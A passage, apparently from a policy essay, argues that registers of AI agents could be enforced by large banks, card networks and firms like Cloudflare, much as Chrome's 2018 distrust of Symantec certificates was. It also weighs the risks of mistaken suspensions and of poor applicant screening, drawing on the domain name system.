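A single root isn't essential, though. Websites get security certificates from many competing issuers, and browsers warn visitors about sites that don't have a valid one. Google lost confidence in Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, and in 2018 its Chrome browser stopped accepting Symantec's old certificates, so websites had to replace them. Google could force this change because so many people used Chrome. Large banks, card networks and companies like Cloudflare could have a similar effect by accepting agents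 only from registers that meet common standards.

Mistakes would then be much more serious, because an agent that lost its entry could lose access to most of the businesses it deals with. Even the domain system hasn't fully dealt with mistaken suspensions. In 2025 NetBeacon proposed a way for owners to challenge them, but ICANN's policymakers chose to work on related domain names and bulk buying first.

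Whoever ran a mandatory register would also need to screen applicants carefully. All 8.5 million domain names that ended up on blocklists had come from accredited registrars.
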